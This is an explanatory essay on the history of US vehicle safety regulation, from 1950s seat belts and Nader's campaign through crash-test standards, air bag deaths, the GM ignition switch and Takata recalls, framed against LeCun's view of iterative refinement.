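Nader and others blame GM for the retreat. They say a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain that the campaign was bad for the whole industry, and that GM lobbied several Ford executives who had once worked for GM. Ronan repeats the story but relies on Nader for the details, and *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*, on the enthusiasts' site Curbside Classic, lists it as one theory among several. Ford was losing to Chevrolet, which gave it a reason to change course even without pressure from GM.

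Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay that followed led to 200,000 deaths. This is almost certainly far too high, because Ronan takes Ford's claim that belts in every vehicle would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000 and multiplies the difference by ten. Tourin estimates that only about 23,700 of those 40,000 people were in passenger cars, so belts would have had to save more than four in five of them. Garrett reports that belts cut major and fatal injuries by about 35 percent. At that rate, if every car had had belts and a third of people had worn them, belts would have saved closer to 2,800 lives a year, or 28,000 over the decade.

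### What the makers did without being told

Nash had tried seat belts before Ford. It put them in 40,000 cars in 1949, but a year later it found only 1,000 in use. George Romney, who headed the company that Nash became part of, told Congress that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out. Nash hadn't done much to explain them, but its experience gave other makers an honest reason to hesitate. Chrysler still began selling belts through its dealers in 1955.

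Efforts to improve door locks went much better. American makers introduced stronger locks on their 1956 models, less than two years after Cornell's first report on ejection. Garrett compared about 8,600 older cars with 5,500 newer ones, all from crashes that injured someone. In the newer cars, front doors opened 33 percent less often, people were thrown out 40 percent less often, and dangerous or fatal injuries were 12 percent less common. Several makers improved their locks again for 1961 and 1962.

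LeCun has this process in mind when he talks about iterative refinement, and no law required it. Investigators found a fault in real crashes, engineers corrected it, and a second study measured how much of the problem remained. The process succeeded partly because drivers only had to close the door for the lock to work. It also depended on the Cornell researchers, whom the Army and public health agencies helped fund, and it did nothing for older cars still on the road.

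The belt needed a better design as well as better publicity. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had worked on ejection seats, designed one in 1959. A single strap crossed the lap and chest and fastened with one buckle beside the hip, so the wearer could put it on with one hand and didn't jackknife in a crash. Volvo began fitting the belt to its cars that year and let other makers use the patent for free. The Flight Safety Foundation credits De Haven with inventing the three-point belt, and he shared an earlier American patent for one, but Bohlin's was the version that spread. Haddon later cited Swedish research showing that such belts cut deaths among drivers and passengers by as much as 80 percent. American makers could have copied Bohlin's design at any time, but few of their cars had a shoulder belt until a federal rule required one in 1968.

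## What did the 1966 safety law change?

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the US government the power to set safety requirements for every new car and to require carmakers to act on dangerous defects in cars they had already sold. Until then, the states had regulated equipment such as brakes and headlamps, often by copying the recommendations of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional association. Few rules dealt with protecting people in a crash.

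### Crashes as an epidemic

*Wrong Turn*, by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, describes how Daniel Patrick Moynihan met William Haddon in 1958. Moynihan, then an aide to the governor of New York, was chairing a meeting on traffic safety, and Haddon, a young man at the back, kept asking pointed questions. He wanted to know what data Moynihan was using, and Moynihan wasn't using any.

Haddon had just left Harvard's School of Public Health, and he thought about crashes the way an epidemiologist thinks about disease. He thought drivers were error-prone and hard to educate, so he wanted cars that would protect people whatever the driver did, just as chlorine in a city's water supply protects people from typhoid whether or not they boil their water.

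Moynihan made this case in a 1959 article, "Epidemic on the Highways". Nader published a similar article the same month, and in 1964 Moynihan, then at the Labor Department, hired him as a consultant at $50 a day. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history written for the federal roads agency, describes what happened next.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused carmakers of selling cars they could easily have made safer, and the main road safety organisations of taking the industry's money and blaming drivers. In February 1966 he testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Abraham Ribicoff, which had been holding hearings on road safety for almost a year. Nader told the senators that people would go on making mistakes, looking out of the window and driving drunk, so the car itself should be "a second line of defense".

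GM had meanwhile hired a lawyer, who hired a private detective to find something that would discredit Nader. Investigators asked his friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether his Lebanese parents had made him anti-Semitic. The day after he testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building. Ribicoff's chief counsel told the senator that "a strong auto safety bill has been passed".

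GM admitted to the investigation on 9 March, and its president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing on 22 March. Nader's book became a bestseller. Nader sued GM, which paid him $425,000 in 1970. He promised to spend the money, after expenses, on monitoring GM.

President Lyndon Johnson had sent his proposals to Congress a week before GM's admission, so the scandal wasn't the only reason for the law, but it probably made the law stronger. Senate committees toughened Johnson's proposals, and the House toughened them again. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed its own by 317 to 0 in August. Johnson signed the final version on 9 September, along with a companion law on state programmes for drivers and roads. He put Haddon in charge of both. Haddon's agency became NHTSA in 1970.

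### Was Nader right about the Corvair?

The best-known chapter of Nader's book is about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small GM car with a rear engine. Nader called it a "one-car accident," claiming that the back of the 1960–63 models could suddenly break away in a turn and roll the car over. GM sold an optional kit that improved the rear suspension, and it changed the design for 1964.

After three letters from Nader, NHTSA tested a 1963 Corvair against a later Corvair and four other small cars of the period. Its engineers fitted the cars with outriggers, side supports that touch the ground when a car is about to tip over, and measured cornering force in g, as a fraction of the car's weight. In ordinary turns, a car like the Corvair tends to run wide, as drivers expect. NHTSA found that the Corvair began to turn more sharply than the driver intended at 0.4 to 0.5 g and went out of control at about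 0.6 g, much like the other cars. Drivers rarely corner at more than 0.3 g. The Corvair's outriggers never touched the ground, but the Volkswagen's did repeatedly.

NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the car had no abnormal tendency to lose control or roll over. Three outside engineers endorsed the work. Nader called it "a shoddy, internally contradictory whitewash", according to *This Day In History*.

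Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* raises a good objection, unrelated to bias, that NHTSA loaded every car to its maximum weight for the tests. In a lightly loaded Corvair, the rear wheels leaned outward at the top, and in a fast turn the outer wheel could tuck under the body and lose its grip. Added weight lowered the body and brought the wheels closer to upright. In 1960, the racing driver Jerry Titus found that the car's nasty loss of grip largely disappeared when he put sandbags behind the driver's seat. One of Nader's associates had asked NHTSA to test the cars fully loaded as well, but it tested them only fully loaded.

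The 1972 tests are decent evidence that a Corvair full of people and luggage handled no worse than its rivals, but much weaker evidence about a Corvair with only the driver in it, as many people would have driven it. Being steadier than a 1962 Volkswagen is also a weak defence. NHTSA had to compare the Corvair with other cars because it had no handling standard to test it against. The case for the safety law didn't depend on the result, because people needed protection in crashes whether or not the Corvair caused more of them.

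### How the law works

A federal safety standard sets the result a car must achieve in a specified test and leaves the design to the maker. The standard for steering columns, for example, limits the force on a driver's chest. Makers met it with six main designs, and some Fiats and BMWs met it without any special device because their columns and steering wheels were flexible enough.

The carmaker tests the car and certifies, on a label by the driver's door, that it meets every standard. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale (Canis 2020, *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a report for Congress). It buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. LeCun told Thompson that AI for driver assistance already needs government authorisation. That describes Europe, where governments approve new models before sale, better than the United States.

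The law also covers defects that no standard anticipated, such as a part that breaks. The 1966 Act required makers to notify owners of these defects, and in 1974 Congress also required makers to repair them for free. Owners still have to bring their cars in, and they did so for about 67 percent of the vehicles recalled between 2010 and 2014. In 2015 NHTSA ordered the largest recall in history, of more than 63 million Takata air bags, and five years later nearly 16 million of them were still in cars.

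NHTSA also keeps a public database of fatal crashes since 1975, which records when and where each crash happened, the vehicles and people involved, and how the vehicles were moving. Anyone can use it to check whether a safety device works. For instance, a researcher can judge the new steering columns by comparing drivers' and passengers' deaths in frontal crashes, because passengers don't have a steering column in front of them.

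New standards apply only to new cars, so they take many years to have their full effect. The average car or light truck on American roads in 2019 was almost twelve years old. NHTSA required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in all new cars from the 2012 model year. Only 22 percent of the cars and light trucks on the road had it that year, although carmakers had been selling it since 1998.

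### From GM's workshop to a federal rule

In the early 1960s, a steering column was still a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub, and a crash could drive it into the driver's chest. Investigators in Ann Arbor, Michigan, studied 78 drivers who died between 1961 and 1965 and attributed 24 of the deaths to the steering assembly. In 18 of those, the column had moved back toward the driver, and the investigators thought that even lap and shoulder belts wouldn't have saved the driver.

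GM had started work on a collapsible steering column in 1959, according to *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 1981). Its first design, an aluminium tube that turned itself inside out as the column shortened, did badly in tests. The second had slots that let it fold up like a Japanese lantern. It worked better but couldn't fold far enough. The third was a tube of diamond-shaped metal mesh that crumpled in five places, one after another, and could shorten by more than eight inches. GM added a bracket that let the column move forward when the driver hit it, but not back toward him. *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column* (Skeels, 1966) reports that the column was standard on every 1967 GM car and on some competitors' cars.

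The rule developed alongside the device. Cornell's researchers worked out test procedures. In December 1965 the SAE published a method for testing columns, but it set no pass mark. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys the government's cars, set the pass mark. Congress had told it in 1964 to require safety equipment on them, and in March 1966 it proposed two limits for steering columns:

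- When a block shaped like a human torso, weighing 75 to 80 pounds, hits the steering wheel at 15 mph, the force must not exceed 2,500 pounds.
- When the car hits a wall at 30 mph, the top of the column must not move back more than five inches.

The first limit implies a minimum stopping distance. A block weighing 77.5 pounds and moving at 15 mph (22 feet per second) has about 580 foot-pounds of energy. Stopping it with a steady force of 2,500 pounds requires a distance of 580 / 2,500 feet, or about 2.8 inches. The block and the steering assembly together have to give way by at least that much. The old rigid column hardly gave way.

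In February 1967 Haddon's agency adopted both limits, almost unchanged, as Standards 203 and 204. They applied to every car built for sale in the United States from 1 January 1968. All the 1967 models from GM, Chrysler and American Motors already had energy-absorbing columns. Ford's had only a padded hub, but Ford switched to energy-absorbing columns for 1968.

Like the door locks of 1956, the steering column is a fairly good example of the process LeCun describes. GM's engineers worked on it for seven years, threw out two designs and had it ready before any law covered cars sold to ordinary buyers. The standards made sure that every maker used something like it and that nobody could later drop it to save money. It is harder to say how voluntarily the industry adopted it, because the 1967 models went on sale just as Congress was passing the safety law, and GSA had already published its limits.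 Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, refused to guess which changes the makers would have made anyway.

Kahane estimated that the two standards would prevent 1,300 deaths a year once every car met them, at a lifetime cost of about $10 a car. But he found that the columns shortened properly in only about half of the crashes in which a driver hit them hard. Makers had built columns that passed the test, in which a block pushes almost straight along the column. Real drivers often hit the column at an angle, and the sliding parts jam.

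NHTSA proposed a stricter test in 1970, with a faster block and a lower limit on force, but dropped it after every manufacturer objected. Kahane suggested adding an angled impact. Some sporty cars kept their thin metal steering wheel spokes because the standard didn't require anything better.

### How much was new in the first standards?

Like the steering column standard, most of the first safety standards drew on existing requirements or practice. Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, list the origins of the 22 original standards for passenger cars. Sixteen came wholly or partly from GSA's requirements for government cars, which makers had to meet only if they wanted to sell to the government. Most of the rest came from existing professional or government standards, and the one on installing seat belts came from what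 the industry was already doing. Every car already had the windscreen wipers and door latches that the rules called for. Only the standard for wheel nuts and discs had no research behind it, and the industry thought it frivolous.

Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry considered all the other standards good or at least acceptable. Their source is Arch Doty, who had followed the standards for the carmakers' trade association and made this judgement about ten years later. Carmakers objected more strongly at the time. Ford wrote to Haddon in January 1967 that many of the standards couldn't be met in the time allowed, and the industry went to court over the one on padded interiors. In the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), Nader recalls Henry Ford II saying that the industry would have to close down unless the government weakened its proposals. About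 ten years later, Henry Ford II said on television that regulation had made cars safer.

Later standards required more changes that carmakers hadn't already decided to make, and carmakers liked them less. Doty's list marks four of the ten standards adopted between 1969 and 1971 as a nuisance or of doubtful value. One of the four required head restraints, which protect the neck when another car hits from behind.

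At first, the law mostly spread safety equipment that engineers already knew how to make. This still mattered because the equipment was no longer optional for buyers or makers. Every maker also had to bear the cost at the same time, so none lost sales to a rival that spent the money on styling instead.

### What happens in a crash test

The torso-shaped block is a crude model of a driver. Modern crash tests use dummies with roughly the weight, shape and joints of a person. Engineers belt a dummy into the seat, a cable pulls the car into a barrier, and sensors in the dummy's head, chest and legs record what happens over about a tenth of a second.

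For the head, the engineers calculate the head injury criterion:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

Here *A* is the head's average acceleration, in g, between the times *t₁* and *t₂*, in seconds. The engineers use whichever interval gives the highest score. An average of 60 g for 36 thousandths of a second gives 0.036 × 60^2.5, or about 1,000, which was the legal limit for many years. The limit is now 700, over no more than 15 thousandths of a second. Doubling the length of a blow at the same acceleration doubles the score, but doubling the acceleration raises it almost sixfold, so designers gain a lot by spreading a blow over more time. Sensors also measure how far the ribs are pushed in, which for an average-sized male dummy must be no more than 63 millimetres, and the force along each thigh, which must stay below about a tonne.

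A maker can't legally sell a car that fails a compulsory test, but a car that barely passes gets the same label as one that passes easily, so buyers can't tell them apart. In 1979 NHTSA began a separate programme that crashed new cars into a wall at 35 mph and published the results. The compulsory barrier tests of the time were run at 30 mph, so the new crashes had 36 percent more energy. Since the 1994 models, NHTSA has given the results as one to five stars.

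A maker can legally sell a one-star car. The rating works by letting buyers compare cars on safety as easily as on looks, but it stops being useful once every car does well. By the 2000s nearly all new cars were getting four or five stars, and NHTSA made high ratings harder to earn starting with 2011 models.

IIHS, which car insurers fund, has run its own ratings since 1995. It has no legal power over carmakers, but one of its tests led to major redesigns. In 2012 it began crashing cars into a barrier at 40 mph so that only the outer quarter of the front end hit it, as when a car clips a tree or pole. This kind of crash misses the main energy-absorbing beams in the front of the car and can push the front wheel back into the driver's footwell. Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all mid-sized luxury models, earned one of the top two grades.

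Makers responded by strengthening the frame around the driver and adding structure at the front corners, and within a few years many models had good ratings. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings, and only one did as well. Some makers had evidently strengthened the side that IIHS tested, and in 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side too.

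### The GM ignition switch

Crash tests and standards catch faults that someone has thought to look for. The system relies on carmakers to notice and report other defects, which GM failed to do for more than a decade.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. According to Jotwell, a bump from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags.

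Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 although he knew it fell short of GM's own specification, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). Complaints about stalling followed. In 2005 GM's safety director, Gay Kent, drove a Cobalt around a company parking lot and rubbed her jeans against the key fob to see whether she could make the car stall. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that in June a colleague who had studied the problem concluded it was a limited concern and needed no more work. GM's staff saw stalling as an inconvenience because they hadn't realized that it also switched off the air bags.

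In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a better switch with a stronger spring, and it went into new cars. He didn't change the part number, so GM's records made the old and new switches look the same. A GM investigator later noticed that the air bag failures stopped after the 2007 models and asked whether the switch had changed. In 2009 DeGiorgio said it hadn't, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), and he later said under oath that he didn't remember authorising the change. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning the company about the cases.

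An expert working for people suing GM settled the matter by X-raying switches from older and newer cars and finding that they were different, as Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, nearly eight years after DeGiorgio approved the repair, and eventually recalled 2.6 million of them for the switch.

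GM at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, but the fund it later set up to compensate victims accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long, as he told senators in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). His report criticised dozens of employees but put much of the blame on DeGiorgio. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a watchdog group that Nader helped found, complained to Valukas that his report was close to a defence against criminal charges. The group also said that the death and injury reports GM filed under the government's early-warning system had shown deaths linked to the switch as early as 2004.

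If so, NHTSA could have noticed too, since makers send it those reports. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating Cobalts whose air bags hadn't inflated, but the agency decided against it. Canis notes that the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in NHTSA's defect investigations in 2015 and again in 2018.

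## What happened when seat belts and air bags were made compulsory?

From January 1968, every new car sold in the United States had to have seat belts. Fifteen years later, only 14 percent of drivers wore them, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 account of the problems with air bags and the response to them. Regulators tried a device that forced people to buckle up, and then air bags, which required no action from occupants, but fines did more than either to get people to wear belts.

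### The car that wouldn't start

Around 1970 the government and safety groups ran advertisements urging people to buckle up, with little effect. From January 1972, NHTSA required carmakers to install either a passive restraint, such as an air bag, which protects people without any action on their part, or a light and a buzzer that went off for at least a minute if someone in the front wasn't wearing a belt. Nearly all of them chose the buzzer. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how drivers got around the buzzer by leaving the belt fastened and tucked behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it couldn't wind back.

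NHTSA wanted passive restraints in every car, but when it became clear that these would be late, the agency ordered a stopgap called the ignition interlock for the 1974 models. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches.

NHTSA had hardly tested the interlock. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study that the agency had paid for, and its subjects were driving rental cars. They wore belts on 23 percent of trips in ordinary cars, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and 56 percent in cars with the interlock. The small difference between the buzzer and the interlock could have been due to chance, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect either device in a car of their own. Another study had already found that the buzzer made no detectable difference in privately owned cars, probably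 because people are more likely to tamper with their own cars than with rented ones.

The interlock worked at first. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. The 1974 models also had a lap and shoulder belt in one piece, so the interlock may not account for the whole difference. But belt use was lower in later cars that had the improved belts without the interlock, which suggests that the interlock accounts for most of it.

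Owners hated the interlock, and many disconnected it or found a way around it. Congress reportedly got more letters complaining about it than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, President Gerald Ford signed a law that stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress did not change the ban until 2012, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

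NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. It then tested reminders like these in 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport. In cars with the new chime, 13.1 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder. The chime was still the federal standard in 2004.

Congress corrected NHTSA's mistake in about a year, which is quick. But it was responding to complaints, and the people who complained were not the ones who stood to lose most from its decision. Someone who survived a crash because the interlock had made him buckle up might never have known it, so he wouldn't have written to Congress to defend it.

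### Fines

In 1970, the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make people wear seat belts. New York became the first American state to do so in 1984.

That year the US transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, gave carmakers a reason to want such laws. She ordered them to put passive restraints in all new cars by the 1990 models, but said she might drop the order if states with two-thirds of the country's people had passed belt laws by April 1989. The industry, much of which had resisted belts in the 1950s, set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to persuade states to fine people for not wearing them. By the time the group closed in 1992, belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans. But the states had missed Dole's threshold, so the carmakers had to install the passive restraints.

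Belt use reached 68 percent in 1994 and 84 percent in 2009. In June 2025 it was 91.3 percent among people in front seats, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), which is based on roadside observation of passing cars. Enforcement made a difference. Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others allow a ticket only if police have stopped the car for something else. In 2002 belt use was 80 percent in the stricter states and 69 percent in the rest, including New Hampshire, which still has no belt law for adults. The gap has since shrunk to about three points.

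The 9 percent of people who still didn't wear belts made up 40 percent of those who died in front seats during the day in 2024, so an unbelted person was almost seven times as likely to die as a belted one. NHTSA estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, which by itself would make unbelted people less than twice as likely to die. Most of the gap probably comes from other differences between the two groups. Unbelted people may drive faster or drink more, and so have worse crashes. The laws seem to have persuaded the more cautious drivers to wear belts first.

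### Twenty-eight years to an air bag

Federal regulators first proposed in July 1969 that cars should protect people automatically, and they expected carmakers to use air bags. GM sold up to 10,000 cars with optional air bags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped, saying customers weren't interested.

The interlock had made it politically harder to require passive restraints. In a 1976 statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the transport secretary, William Coleman, said that compulsory passive restraints had become increasingly controversial, and mentioned the public's unhappiness with the interlock. He chose a trial programme instead. His successor ordered passive restraints for all new cars by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration postponed the order, then cancelled it in October 1981.

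The rule let carmakers choose between air bags and automatic belts, which move into place when someone gets in and shuts the door. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car, and most of these belts would have a buckle that the owner could undo and leave undone. NHTSA cancelled the rule because it doubted that people would leave the belts fastened, and after the interlock it had good grounds for that doubt.

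State Farm, an insurance company that had to pay when its customers got hurt, sued NHTSA. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that if automatic belts wouldn't work, the obvious alternative was to require air bags, which the agency hadn't considered. Five of them also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. A driver has to remember to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt stays in use unless he takes the trouble to disconnect it. By the Court's count, the agency had issued about 60 notices on the subject, imposing the requirement, withdrawing it, imposing it again and withdrawing it again.

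The Court sent the question back to the government without ordering anyone to install air bags. The government suspended the rule for another year, according to the Federal Register (1984), and then issued Dole's order, which covered 10 percent of each maker's 1987 cars, 25 percent of its 1988 cars, 40 percent of its 1989 cars and every car after that.

As NHTSA had predicted in 1981, most makers started with automatic belts. In the most popular kind, a motor ran the shoulder belt along a rail above the door, but people still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. Anyone who forgot could slide out under the shoulder belt in a crash. The belts were awkward and unreliable, and within a few years the makers had switched to air bags, which Dole's order also allowed. Chrysler made a driver's air bag standard in all its 1990 cars. In 1991 Congress required air bags for both front seats in all cars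 built after 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

### When the safety device killed people

An air bag has to inflate very fast. If a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and its front crumples by 0.6 metres, it stops in about 0.09 seconds. After 0.05 seconds, an unbelted passenger has already moved almost 20 centimetres toward the dashboard, and the bag has to fill the space in front of him before he crosses it. The federal crash test required the bag to catch an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which made sense when so few people wore belts. Makers met the test with powerful bags, which can kill someone whose head is against the cover when the bag inflates.

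NHTSA's special crash investigators, a small team that examines unusual crashes, confirmed the first death caused by an air bag in 1991. The agency told the team to find all the others. For each death, investigators estimated how much speed the car had lost, worked out where the person had been when the bag went off, and collected medical records, which often took months. They found the first child's death in 1993. The first baby on their list to die in a rear-facing seat, in July 1995, was a three-week-old girl who had been strapped in correctly.

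These people died in crashes they should have survived, some at speeds below 10 miles an hour, and all of them were in the way of the bag as it opened. Some were in its path before the crash, such as babies whose rear-facing seats put their heads close to the dashboard. In October 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show* reported that 15 of the 18 drivers killed so far were women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 5 inches tall, who tend to sit close to the wheel. Others slid into the bag's path when the driver braked. The investigators' final list of people killed by the passenger's air bag included 138 children who were unrestrained or badly belted, 115 of whom died after hard braking.

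NHTSA warned parents in 1991 about the danger of air bags to babies in child seats, four years before the first baby on that list died. But in 1996, 78 percent of parents in a national survey still thought it was safe for a child of eight or younger to ride in front of an air bag.

The table below shows the deaths that investigators eventually confirmed for selected years, from NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009).

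| Year of crash | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1994 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 1996 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 1997 | 31 | 21 | 52 |
| 1998 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 2000 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 2004 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2008 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The full count of people killed by air bags in minor and moderate crashes from 1990 to the end of 2008 is 296, including 191 children. The count excludes severe crashes because nobody could tell whether the bag or the crash had killed the person. NHTSA estimates that air bags saved about 28,000 people over the same period.

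The ratio of lives saved to lives lost was much worse for passengers than for drivers. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had so far saved 1,500 drivers and killed 19, a ratio of almost 80 to 1. On the passenger side they had saved 164 people and killed 32, or about 5 to 1, and 31 of the 32 were children. Most of the passengers saved were presumably adults, so passenger air bags may well have been killing more children than they saved.

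### How the air bag got fixed

The quickest remedy was to move children to the back seat. In January 1996, NHTSA and two other safety bodies brought together carmakers, insurers and police, who pledged almost $10 million for a campaign to encourage this and to get everyone to wear seat belts. By 2002, only 18 percent of parents thought the front seat was safe for young children. Crash records from three states show that parents acted on this belief, at least with the youngest. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children under four who rode in front fell from 26 to 8 percent, and their air bag deaths fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, neither the share in front nor the number of air bag deaths changed much.

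NHTSA also had to change its own rule, because a gentler bag might have failed the test with the unbelted dummy. In March 1997 the agency let makers use a milder test instead, in which a sled slows the car without crashing it into a wall. Within months, makers put weaker bags into their 1998 models. The pressure in the new bags rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly.

Passenger air bags in 1998 cars were much less dangerous to children. Each year, they killed 0.54 children per million bags in 1995 models, 0.23 in 1997 models and 0.065 in 1998 models. The drop between the 1995 and 1997 models came before the redesign, so it probably reflects the campaign. The campaign can't easily explain the further fall of almost three-quarters between the 1997 and 1998 models.

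In May 2000, NHTSA required air bags that do less harm to small adults and children, for example by sensing a person's weight or position and inflating more gently or not at all. Carmakers began phasing these in with the 2003 models, and by September 2007 every new car and light truck had to have them. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from air bags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

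The air bag redesign is one of the best examples in car history of what LeCun calls iterative refinement. People found a lethal fault in a useful device, worked out the cause and fixed it while keeping the device. The weaker bags came four years after the first child's death, and the redesign ended fourteen years after it. The makers did the engineering, but a government agency investigated the deaths one by one and wrote the rules, including the one that had encouraged makers to build such forceful bags.

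The fix was also incomplete. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998, and most vehicles of that age kept their original air bags until they were scrapped. From late 1997, owners could apply to NHTSA for permission to have a dealer install an on-off switch. Other owners had to rely on warning labels and on moving passengers to the back seat.

### Takata

The Japanese company Takata was one of the world's largest suppliers of air bags. Its inflators were metal canisters of propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which burns to produce the gas that fills the bag. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant breaks down and burns too quickly. The canister can then burst and throw pieces of metal at the driver or passenger.

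A crash test of a new car would miss this fault, which develops with age. But Takata had seen warning signs in its own tests. The company admitted giving carmakers false test data from 2000 to 2015, even after inflators had begun killing people, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Prosecutors also charged three former executives, alleging that they hid tests showing as early as 2000 that inflators could rupture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017).

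Deaths from Takata's faulty air bag inflators began in 2009. Honda was recalling some cars by 2011, but NHTSA didn't open a formal investigation until June 2014, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. In 2015 NHTSA made Takata sign a consent order and took charge of the repairs. There weren't nearly enough parts, so it ordered carmakers to start with the oldest cars in the hottest and most humid places. Some owners got a new inflator of the same faulty design, on the theory that a new one was safer than an old one. In January 2020 those replacements were recalled too, Thorbecke (2020) reported in *An additional 10 million Takata air bag inflators being recalled*.

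Carmakers were slow as well. Twelve of them had cars in the three most urgent groups, and NHTSA found that none had finished repairing them by the deadline at the end of 2017. GM, Ford and Mazda asked the agency to exempt some of their vehicles, arguing that the defect didn't affect safety. NHTSA refused, and they had to recall another 8.6 million.

Carmakers couldn't always reach the owners of recalled cars, even after many attempts. Honda recalled one 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to contact its buyer, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Nobody brought the car in, and its air bag inflator later killed someone in Kentucky.

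Exploding Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400, by NHTSA's count. The recalls cover about 67 million inflators there and more than 100 million worldwide. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017. The harm was limited, and small compared with the harm from ordinary crashes. NHTSA told most owners to leave a recalled air bag switched on until it was repaired, because it was still much more likely to protect them than to hurt them. But fixing the problem has taken longer than redesigning the air bag did in the 1990s, partly because Takata knew about the problem and hid it.

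The Takata air bag recalls are still going on. All 28 deaths were caused by inflators without a drying agent, and for years those with one seemed safer. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two companies recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contained the drying agent. None of these inflators had ruptured, but independent laboratories that tested them and simulated how they age had found early signs that the propellant was breaking down. The oldest recalled vehicles are from 2002.

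## How much of the fall in deaths came from regulation?

NHTSA estimates that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, and it credits federal safety standards with almost two-thirds of them. Some economists and safety researchers think these estimates are far too high. They point out that the death rate was falling quickly long before 1966, and some argue that people in safer cars drive more dangerously.

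### Counting people who didn't die

NHTSA uses data on people who died in crashes to estimate how many people seat belts saved. Nobody can list the people saved, because many of them walked away from a crash. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes the method he used at the agency.

NHTSA first measures how well each device works, usually by comparing deaths in cars of the same model built just before and just after the device was added. For seat belts, it can also compare drivers with front passengers in cars where only one of the two wore a belt. Both were in the same crash, so if the unbelted ones die more often, crash severity can't be the reason.

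Kahane illustrates the next step with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, so 879 of these drivers would still have died in cars that had them. If the drivers had also worn lap and shoulder belts, which cut the remaining risk by 42 percent, 510 would have died. Air bags would have cut the remaining deaths by 25.3 percent, to 381.

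With real crashes the calculation runs backward. Suppose the government's records contain 381 belted drivers who died in frontal crashes in cars with air bags and modern steering columns. Kahane takes away the air bags and gets 510 deaths. He takes away the belts and gets 879, then puts back the rigid columns and gets 1,000. He infers that another 619 drivers survived crashes that would have killed them in a 1960 car. At each step,

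lives saved = deaths × e / (1 − e)

where *e* is the fraction of deaths that the device prevents. For air bags that gives 381 × 0.253 / 0.747, or 129 lives.

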